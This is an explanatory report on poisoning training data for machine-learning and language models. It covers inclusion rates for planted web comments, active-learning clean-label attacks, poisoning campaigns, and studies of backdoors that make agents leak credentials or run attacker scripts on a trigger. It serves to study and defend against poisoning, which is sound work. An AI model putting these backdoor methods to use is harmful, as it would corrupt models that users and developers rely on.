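Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. To estimate the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. To estimate the other two, they simulated the attack, because posting on real sites could have harmed people. They replaced existing comments in the archived pages with their own questions and answers, averaging about 38 words, and ran the pages through the software that developers use.

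Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, preserved 71.9% of the comments. Filtering removed far more. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, a test for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, which leaves 5.5%. The whole product is therefore

*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%*

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) The filters score each page as a whole, so a comment is kept or removed along with the article above it, and its wording seems to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

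An attacker who wants *n* documents in the dataset has to try about *n* / *P(included)* pages. Other researchers have planted backdoors with 250 documents, which at this rate would mean trying 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, pages. Most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would post about 6,500 comments, which is a modest job for automated software.

The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% counts all pages that show comments, including those where a stranger couldn't add one. In a separate tally by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without creating an account. If the attacker used only such pages, and comments survived equally well on them, the number of attempts would exceed 800,000. The simulation also leaves out moderators and any spam protection not visible in a page's code.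 It starts from pages that a crawler had already collected, whereas a real comment would have to stay up until the crawler's next visit, if there was one.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than all of Wikipedia supplies. The comparison holds only if the attacker tries every page in the archive, so it is a better guide to how much an attacker could add than to how much any likely campaign would add. The calculation also depends on one developer's filters, and others may be stricter or looser.

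The same method ruled out advertisements as a way to add training data, even though automated advertising lets a stranger put material on thousands of sites without their owners' approval. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with software that runs the code, most advertisements appeared in frames whose contents are inaccessible from the surrounding page. A few slots contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's suggested topics and stray fragments of code rather than anything from advertisers.

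Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In a simulation of this step, a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents. The trigger phrase of a backdoor survived in only 6.7%, so an attacker who needed it intact would need about fifteen times as many attempts as without the rewriting.

### What the comments did to models

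To measure the effect of comments that do get through, Graf and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with small amounts of poison. The poison was a set of questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded how often the model rated the attacker's preferred statement as more probable. Models trained without poison did so 51% to 57% of the time.

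The researchers tested each model before and after instruction tuning, a later round of training on example requests and suitable answers. The tuning data contained no poison. The table gives the percentage-point increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size for the smallest and largest shares of poison in the training text.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
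|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the larger share of poison moved every model by about 20 points. The effect of the smaller share grew with model size, perhaps because the researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text. At the same percentage, the largest model's training data contained twenty times as much poison as the smallest's.

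Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in large models. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in the large models is so small that chance may explain some of it, since the 709-million-parameter model shifted less with 0.1% poison than with 0.001%. When the researchers removed the question and answer labels from the comments, which makes the comments harder to spot, the effect on the largest model disappeared after tuning. The experiment can't show whether the effect keeps shrinking in the much larger models that companies deploy.

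Shifting a model's preferences in this way would also take far more than 250 documents. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the simulation. With a 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to try commenting on about eight million pages.

### Submissions that the model helps to select

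A deployed model that learns from new data gives outsiders a shorter route, because its developer is asking for submissions. Labelling them all by hand would be expensive, so many developers use active learning, in which the system chooses the examples that seem most worth a human's time. A common rule uses the margin between the model's confidence in its first and second choices of label:

*margin(x) = highest confidence − second-highest confidence*

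If a classifier gives a picture a 48% probability of showing a dog and a 45% probability of showing a wolf, the margin is 0.03 and the system sends the picture to a human labeller. If the probabilities are 95% and 2%, the system doesn't request a label. The selection *S* now depends on the model's uncertainty, and an outsider who can use the model can find out what makes it uncertain. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, had already observed that such systems will often select planted examples.

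*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021), an earlier paper by the Intel scheme's lead author, considers an outsider who wants to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. The outsider can send it pictures and submit unlabelled ones for retraining, but cannot see its weights or architecture. The trigger has to be faint enough for a human labeller to ignore, but it must also make the classifier unsure, or the picture will never reach the labeller.

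They tested the attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. After retraining, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 90% of images carrying the trigger, and its accuracy on other images did not fall. The attacker's pictures made up less than 0.1% of the training data. On two collections of much smaller images, the average success rates were 68% and 48%. Preparing the trigger took up to 520,000 queries to the classifier, which an attentive company might notice.

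The researchers also tested the labelling stage with real people. In June 2020 they set up their own classifier on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform. By default, SageMaker sent an image to human labellers if its margin was below 0.5, and all the triggered images met that condition. They mixed 210 triggered images with 790 ordinary ones and had paid workers label them. The workers gave the triggered images the label the attacker wanted 98.1% of the time and labelled the ordinary images correctly 99.1% of the time.

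The workers correctly labelled a photograph of a Rottweiler with a faint pattern over it as a Rottweiler, which was the label the attacker wanted. The harm came from what the classifier learned to associate with the pattern. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that two such attacks were effective across three datasets and three rules for selecting examples.

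The Double-Cross outsider still cannot decide which examples the company keeps, but can predict this well. In the Intel scheme, this outsider can both contribute to the dataset and indirectly inspect the model. A defender who recorded only the ability to contribute would underestimate how many planted examples get through. Retraining also gives the outsider repeated chances. In one comparison, planting 256 triggered images in each of two rounds worked better than planting 512 in a single round, and attracted less attention each time.

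The company can't easily respond by throwing out unusual submissions, because active learning exists to find them. Removing the human labellers doesn't help either. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) studied models that learn from a few labelled examples and many more unlabelled ones, and found that planting examples that made up 0.1% of the dataset was enough to manipulate the result.

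### Live traffic and user ratings

Some systems learn from all the input they receive. A web application firewall, for example, inspects requests to a website and blocks suspicious ones. It can learn what normal requests look like and block the rest, instead of looking for known attacks. Anyone who sends the site a request during the learning period then adds to the firewall's training data.

*WAPP* (2026) reports an experiment on the username field of a test website. The researchers trained the firewall on 990 normal entries plus a varying number of malicious ones, then tried ten attacks. With no malicious entries in the training data, the firewall blocked every attack. With about two (0.2% of the data), it let through 17% of the attacks on average. With about five (0.5%), it let through half, and at 1% or more it let through all of them. It still accepted every legitimate entry in the test,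 so user complaints would not have alerted the site's owner.

The experiment assumes that the malicious entries had got past any existing protection, which is not always easy. A filter that screened the traffic before learning kept all the attacks out, even when 10% of the entries were malicious, but the resulting rules also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames.

Outsiders who submit ratings supply labels instead of examples. *AI Security*, an article on the specialist site PostQuantum, describes buttons such as "report as spam" and "this was not helpful" as labelling interfaces open to anonymous members of the public. If a mail provider retrains its filter on spam reports, a group of users could teach it to block a rival's newsletter by reporting every copy they receive.

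A person who rates a chatbot's answer has slightly more control, because they also wrote the question. If the developer trains on that conversation and its rating, the outsider has supplied everything except the model's answer. Other ratings are also less likely to outweigh a false one, because usually only one person rates a given conversation, while thousands may receive the same newsletter and disagree about it. How much this matters depends on how the developer combines ratings and whether it checks them before training.

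### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used lapsed domains to poison a dataset. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images in a collection of 3.3 million images, they found one whose owner and pictures had both changed. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M either, although their searches covered only poisoning through lapsed domains and, for that dataset, went no later than 2022.

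By 2026, some people were openly trying to poison AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them bad information. One of its centres is a Reddit community that began in January and, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post invented stories written like ordinary conversation.

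In June, one of these stories affected the AI-generated answers of the search engine DuckDuckGo, which reported that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes this partly to the Reddit campaign and partly to the software's errors in combining sources.

The incident shows that outsiders can influence a search summary, which is easier than influencing a model's weights. The software produces such a summary by retrieving current web pages and adding them to the model's prompt. The activists' posts were among those pages, so the false answer could disappear as soon as the search stopped returning them. If the model had learned the story in training, deleting the posts would not have removed it from the weights.

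The same distinction applies to an experiment described in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's website. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page that falsely ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and within 24 hours leading chatbots were repeating its claims. The chatbots probably found the page through live search. Training is an unlikely explanation, despite the post's title, because developers don't normally collect data, train a model and release it within a day. To show an effect on the weights, the journalist would have to question a model with search turned off, and preferably compare its answers with those of a version trained before the page existed.

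A project called Poison Fountain does aim at the weights. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, it started in January and reportedly involves employees of major American AI companies. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage" on it. They ask website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with subtle errors. When the project began, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. The companies can at least collect samples to study, because the project has to serve the faulty code to any crawler that follows the links.

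## How much added data it takes to change a model

Being able to add training data is much more useful to an attacker if a few documents are enough to change the model than if a large part of the dataset is needed. Researchers state the amount needed either as a share of the dataset or as a number of documents. Within a single experiment, either figure can be calculated from the other, but they lead to opposite predictions for larger models, because developers train those on more data. If the required share stays constant, an attacker must add more documents to change a larger model, whereas if the required number stays constant, the same few documents are enough even though they make up a smaller share of the dataset.

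A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. If a backdoor required poisoning 0.1% of the tokens, and each poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one, so the attack would get harder as datasets grew. If the backdoor required a fixed number of documents instead, the extra clean data would offer no protection, and a larger crawl would give the attacker more places to plant the poisoned documents.

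### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to see which forecast was right. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on the amount of text that the rule of thumb recommends, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, repeating each setup three times with different random seeds.

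The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started with an excerpt from an ordinary public document, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the successful dose was

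*250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens*

*420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%*

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the recommended amount of training text. Their share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, but the result hardly changed. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the smaller share of poisoned documents.

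### What an outsider could reproduce

Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples in any way, but their attack did not need all of that power. The poisoned documents consisted of public text, a trigger and random tokens, and did not depend on the rest of the dataset, so an outsider who could only contribute data could have written all of them.

The researchers scattered the 250 documents at random throughout training, but an outsider cannot control when a model sees a page. A developer who shuffles the data thoroughly would scatter the documents in the same way, but one who trains on some sources first and others last would not. The 250 documents also have to reach the dataset, so at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an outsider would have to try to insert many more.

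The way poisoned examples are spread through training also affects how many an attacker needs. In follow-up tests, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But a model learns in batches of examples, adjusting its weights once per batch, and when the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, they needed more of them overall. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments in the right direction. If so, poisoned pages are less effective when concentrated in a few batches than when spread across many.

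In another version of the test, some batches consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Four such batches were enough whether the model was a quarter of the way through training, halfway or almost finished. So the number of poisoned examples needed did not grow with the amount of clean data, but at 1,024 examples per batch it was about 4,000, far more than 250.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. Increasing the Llama dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed. The same was true when they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. At all three dataset sizes they tried, the success rate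 passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results for German, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

*success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)*

According to this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate, whatever that rate is. The formula predicts this trend better than it predicts the number of poisoned examples needed, since it gives 32 to 37 for 80% success, fewer than the experiments required.

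The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights and which an outsider wouldn't know. Reducing it to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The order of the training data also mattered in the Llama tests, where poison worked best when the researchers mixed it evenly with the clean data. If they put it all at the beginning, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. If they put it all at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well at a constant learning rate, but not when the rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many real training runs.

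### Harder behaviours

Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, limited its summary of the findings to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a model could learn. In two studies from 2026, researchers tried to plant backdoors in agents, which are models that run commands or operate other software, and both attacks needed more poisoned data.

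*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) considered an attacker who fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to use. This attacker controls all the training data, but the experiment is useful here because it varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made the agent send the user's credentials to the attacker once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the dataset. It became common from about 1,000.

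Close to the threshold, four runs with the same mixture of data but different random seeds ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The share of poisoned data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when most examples were poisoned. The study supports the case for measuring poison by the number of examples rather than their share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

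*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add text to the general training data, and so is much closer to the outsider with the web page. The researchers trained models from scratch, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. In the most successful version of the attack, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's script when a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model (4 billion parameters) did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate on a single attempt was 50.9%.

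With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five configurations tested. Souly and colleagues tested a simpler behaviour and measured it before any later training, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it does rule out 250 as a general figure. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the training data explains that pattern. However, each result came from a single run, and in the main experiments results varied widely between runs that differed only in their seeds.

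| Behaviour | Training | Too few poisoned examples | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | From scratch, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 | 250 |
| Switching to German | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Fewer than 50 | 50 to 90 |
| Sending credentials to the attacker | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Fewer than 750 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Running the attacker's script when a company's name appears | From scratch, then clean agent training, 4 billion parameters | 250 | About 500,000, with no tests in between |

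The content of the added documents matters as well as their number. Hu and colleagues got their best results from ordinary prose that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. The same share of imitation conversations, in which an assistant carried out the command, had a 3.2% success rate, compared with 92.7% for the prose. Prose is also easier for an outsider to use, because writing it requires no knowledge of how the developer formats conversations.

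### When the amount of clean data matters

Adding clean data sometimes makes poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. When they fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had produced for other users without the instruction, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

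Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear whether German goes with the number task or with Michael. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better clue. They express this in a simplified model, where *L* is the fraction of the hidden behaviour that appears in response to the trigger:

*L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))*

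Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. The value of *q* ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they are the same kind of task. The constant *a* represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and *c* its resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an *L* of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. With 250 poisoned examples, *L* could not exceed 14%, however much clean data the developer added.

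The effect depends on the kind of clean data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German at all. Very heavy dilution also weakened the backdoor again, once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. That limit can't be universal, because the 250 documents in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model must have been much sparser.

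Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which dilution did protect a model. Researchers tried to plant a general-purpose backdoor through human preference ratings, but failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the ratings. For some kinds of training, then, the number of poisoned examples isn't enough to predict whether an attack will work.

It doesn't work for every aim either. An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, as the organisers of Poison Fountain do. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. This increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

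*Δ ≈ Cε^a*

If the attacker's contribution stays the same while the dataset grows tenfold, ε falls to about a tenth and the damage falls by a factor of 10^*a*, as long as *C* and *a* stay fixed. In the experiments, both changed with model size and the length of training, so the formula alone can't predict the damage to a large commercial model. Still, it suggests that a small group can't do much general damage to a model trained on most of the public web. A backdoor isn't diluted in this way because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response.

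### Whether the effect survives later training

Developers train a model in several stages, and an outsider's pages usually enter in the first. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through the later stages. When they trained the German-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poisoned data, even among models that had all learned the backdoor almost perfectly.

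The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, longer training reduced it almost to zero. These examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour, so a developer who didn't know what the backdoor did might not be able to match the result.

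Hu and colleagues used a more realistic training sequence. Their developer fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewarded it for completing command-line tasks. The clean data taught the model nothing about the trigger, and the success rate of the file-path backdoor in the largest model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages.

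Later clean training can remove or weaken a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but clean training on preferences then deactivated it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced an agent backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Later reward-based training left much of the remaining effect intact. A version designed to persist still worked 80% of the time in the larger model and 74% in the smaller one after the clean fine-tuning.

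The evidence on model size also conflicts. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of their planted preference for one company over another during instruction tuning, but Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models after all the clean training. One possible reason is that a preference can affect many ordinary answers, which later training then corrects, while a backdoor doesn't show up in them. Neither group tested models close in size to the leading commercial ones.

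### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates can mislead an attacker who has a particular target in mind. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that use no trigger and aim to make an image classifier mislabel one chosen picture. They tried to get each of 100 pictures of planes classified as each of nine other things, such as a ship or a frog, with eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

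This attacker was much stronger than an outsider because it knew the training data and the model's design, and it replaced 1% of the training pictures with subtly altered ones. Even so, the targets that remained hard to attack tended to be pictures that an unpoisoned classifier labelled correctly throughout training, whatever its random starting point. For some of the false labels, the average success rate on these pictures fell to 47.28%, compared with 93.83% for pictures that the classifier labelled inconsistently.

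Language models show a similar spread. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark that covers 12 models, gives average success rates of 22.0% and 12.3% for two story-writing and fact-based tasks, well below those for its main tasks. Success rates also fell steadily as the attacker's intended output became longer. An attacker can choose an easy target if any victim will do, but not if the aim is to harm a particular company or person.

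## What an attacker loses by not seeing the dataset

The attacker in Xu and colleagues' experiment knew the training data, but the outsider with the web page does not. A company might therefore keep its dataset secret, hoping to protect it from contributors as well as thieves. Whether this works depends on how much an attacker gains by reading the other records before deciding what to add.

Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, argue that keeping the dataset secret can make a model much harder to poison. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, conclude that secrecy adds little robustness. These conclusions seem to conflict because Deng and colleagues study an algorithm as people normally run it, while Blanc and Valiant let its owner modify it and collect more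 data.

### Huber's contamination model

Both results build on a model of bad data that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Honest records come from a distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each possible record. (In the earlier formula for the outsider's additions, *D* stood for a dataset.) An attacker chooses a second distribution, *Q*, and the learner receives records from the mixture

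*(1 − η)D + ηQ*

where η is the attacker's share. If η is 0.01, each record has a 99% chance of coming from *D* and a 1% chance of coming from *Q*.

Huber's attacker is oblivious, meaning that the attacker chooses *Q* before the data is drawn. This attacker may know *D* and the learning algorithm exactly, but not which records will be drawn. An adaptive attacker sees the honest records before deciding what to add. Attackers may also remove or replace records, and each kind of corruption has an oblivious and an adaptive form.

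| Corruption | Oblivious example | Adaptive example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The outsider with the web page, who can only contribute | Someone who downloads a public dataset, studies it and submits new entries |
| Subtractive | Someone who changes a filter's rules without seeing the records it will discard | An intruder who reads the stored records and deletes selected ones |
| Replacement | A thief with an upload-only credential who overwrites some of the files | An intruder who looks through the records and switches chosen labels |

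A real outsider is weaker than the oblivious attacker of the theory, having only a rough idea of *D* and perhaps not knowing the algorithm. A proof that an oblivious attacker can do little therefore applies to the outsider too, but a proof that an oblivious attacker can do a lot may not. The outsider is stronger in one respect, because an outsider can plan a set of pages together, while Huber's attacker draws each bad record independently. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) treats coordinated but blind additions as a separate model, which Blanc and Valiant's result also covers. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) defines both an oblivious and an adaptive attacker for the case where every added example must have the correct label, as in a clean-label attack.

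### What an attacker can learn by looking

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example of an algorithm that only an adaptive attacker can break. The algorithm receives a long list of fair coin flips (0s and 1s) and answers "yes" if the number of 1s is a multiple of 100. On an honest list, it answers "yes" about 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker, who adds flips without seeing the list, can hardly change that rate, because nobody can predict the honest total closely enough. An adaptive attacker can count the 1s and add up to 99 more to reach the next multiple of 100, which makes the algorithm always answer "yes".

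Deng and colleagues proved that Lasso, a widely used statistical method, has a similar weakness. Lasso fits a linear formula that predicts an outcome from many features, with a penalty on large coefficients that makes most of them exactly zero. Analysts treat the features with nonzero coefficients as relevant, such as genes that seem to affect how severe a patient's disease becomes. The attacker wants to make an irrelevant feature look relevant, perhaps to advertise a medicine, and can add only a limited number of records, each of limited size.

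With enough features, at least one irrelevant one will probably match the outcome fairly well by chance, and a few extra records will be enough to get it selected. An attacker who reads the data can find that feature. An oblivious attacker knows that it probably exists, but every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be it, and the limit on the size of each record prevents the attacker from promoting them all. Deng and colleagues prove that, for any pair of success rates, there is a setup where no oblivious attacker exceeds the lower rate and an adaptive attacker reaches the higher one.

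They also tested attackers who could see part of the data. Using artificial data with 300 records and 500,000 features, they varied the share of records the attacker could read from none to all, in steps of five percentage points, and counted how many records the attacker had to add to get an irrelevant feature selected. An attacker who saw none of the data needed to add significantly more records than one who saw all of it. Results were similar on two medical datasets, one with 19,993 gene measurements for 187 smokers and the other with 5,748 for 171 patients. Even an attacker who had read half the records could not identify the most vulnerable feature. With pictures of handwritten digits, seeing a much smaller share of the records was enough to help the attacker. The researchers attribute this to that dataset being less noisy.

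### Removing the advantage by subsampling

The owner of the coin-flip algorithm can repair it by collecting more flips than it needs and running it on a random selection of them. An attacker who reads the whole list can still control the total number of 1s, but not the number in a selection that the owner makes afterwards. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that this technique, called subsampling, works for any algorithm if the attacker can only add data and the number of possible records is finite. They note that it would also protect Lasso.

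An algorithm doesn't need the repair if it uses the data only to estimate averages, such as the fraction of emails that contain a certain word, and doesn't depend on their exact values. Blanc and colleagues show that reading the sample gives an attacker almost no advantage against such an algorithm. One example is an algorithm that estimates the fraction of 1s to the nearest percentage point. This doesn't apply to the remainder after dividing by 100, because a tiny change in the data can change it completely.

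Blanc and Valiant, in work first released in 2024 and revised in October 2026, extended the result from additions to other kinds of corruption. They describe each kind with a cost function, ρ(*x*, *y*), which gives the price of changing record *x* into record *y*. Leaving a record alone costs nothing, and a forbidden change has an infinite price. An adaptive attacker may make any set of changes whose average price is at most 1:

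*(1/n) × [ρ(x₁, y₁) + … + ρ(xₙ, yₙ)] ≤ 1*

For replacement, each change uses 1/η units of the attacker's allowance, which is one unit per record. If η is 0.01 and there are 1,000 records, each change uses 100 of the 1,000 units, so the attacker can replace ten records. For deletion, turning a record into a blank uses the same number of units, and no other change is allowed. For addition, the sample contains blank places that the attacker can fill with anything without using any units, but the attacker can't change the honest records. An oblivious attacker follows the same rules but has to decide how to treat each possible record before the sample is drawn, and must stay within the allowance on average.

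The required sample size also depends on the degree of the cost function, *d*, which is the largest number of values any one record could end up with, including its original value. For deletion, *d* is 2, since a record is either kept or deleted. It is also 2 for an attacker who can only switch labels between "spam" and "not spam". For addition, it is roughly the number of possible records, which is usually enormous.

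Suppose an algorithm uses *n* records. Its owner collects a larger number, *m*, which the attacker corrupts, and then runs the algorithm on *n* of them chosen at random. Blanc and Valiant prove that the two attackers are equivalent to within ε if

*m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)*

where *O* means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. "Equivalent" means that, whatever outcome the attackers want, an adaptive attacker's best chance of getting it from the subsampled algorithm differs by at most ε from an oblivious attacker's best chance against the original.

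Subsampling leaves the attacker's share of the data about the same, because a random selection from a dataset with 1% bad records will also contain about 1% bad records. The attacker loses only the benefit of having chosen those records to suit the rest of the dataset.

### Why the proof works

Showing that an adaptive attacker can imitate an oblivious one is fairly easy, but the converse is harder. Blanc and Valiant illustrate the difficulty with another coin example. An attacker who may change half the flips reads them all, then changes the less common side to match the more common one. The result is all heads or all tails, with equal probability. No single oblivious plan can produce this, because a fixed distribution that gives both heads and tails would normally produce a mixture within the same list.

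An oblivious attacker could still produce the same result by tossing a private coin and following either an "all heads" plan or an "all tails" plan. Choosing at random between plans can never do better than always using the best of them. If every adaptive attack on the subsample amounts to a random choice between oblivious plans, an attacker can do just as well without seeing the data by using the best of those plans.

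To find these plans in general, Blanc and Valiant imagine revealing *k* of the corrupted records. These show most of the pattern the attacker imposed, so a small random selection from the rest is then nearly independent, as it would be under an oblivious plan. In the coin example, one revealed flip is enough to identify the plan, but in general *k* has to be about *n*² ln *d* / ε².

Revealing more records ties each plan more closely to one particular sample, and the plan may then exceed the limits on an oblivious attacker. The error from this is at most about *n*√(*k* ln *d* / *m*), so keeping it near ε requires *m* to be about *n*²*k* ln *d* / ε². Substituting the value of *k* gives the *n*⁴(ln *d*)² / ε⁴ in the theorem.

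### How much extra data it takes

For an algorithm that uses 1,000 records, an attacker who can only delete, and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives

*1,000⁴ × (ln 2)² / 0.1⁴ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵*

before the unknown constant. The owner would have to collect nearly five quadrillion records and discard almost all of them. By comparison, the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch used 260 billion tokens.

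The figure is even larger for additions. If each record contains 1,000 bits, ln *d* is about 693 and the figure is 4.8 × 10²¹. The older bound from Blanc and colleagues, which applies only to additions, is proportional to *n*⁴ ln *d* / ε² and gives about 7 × 10¹⁶, which is far smaller but still impractical.

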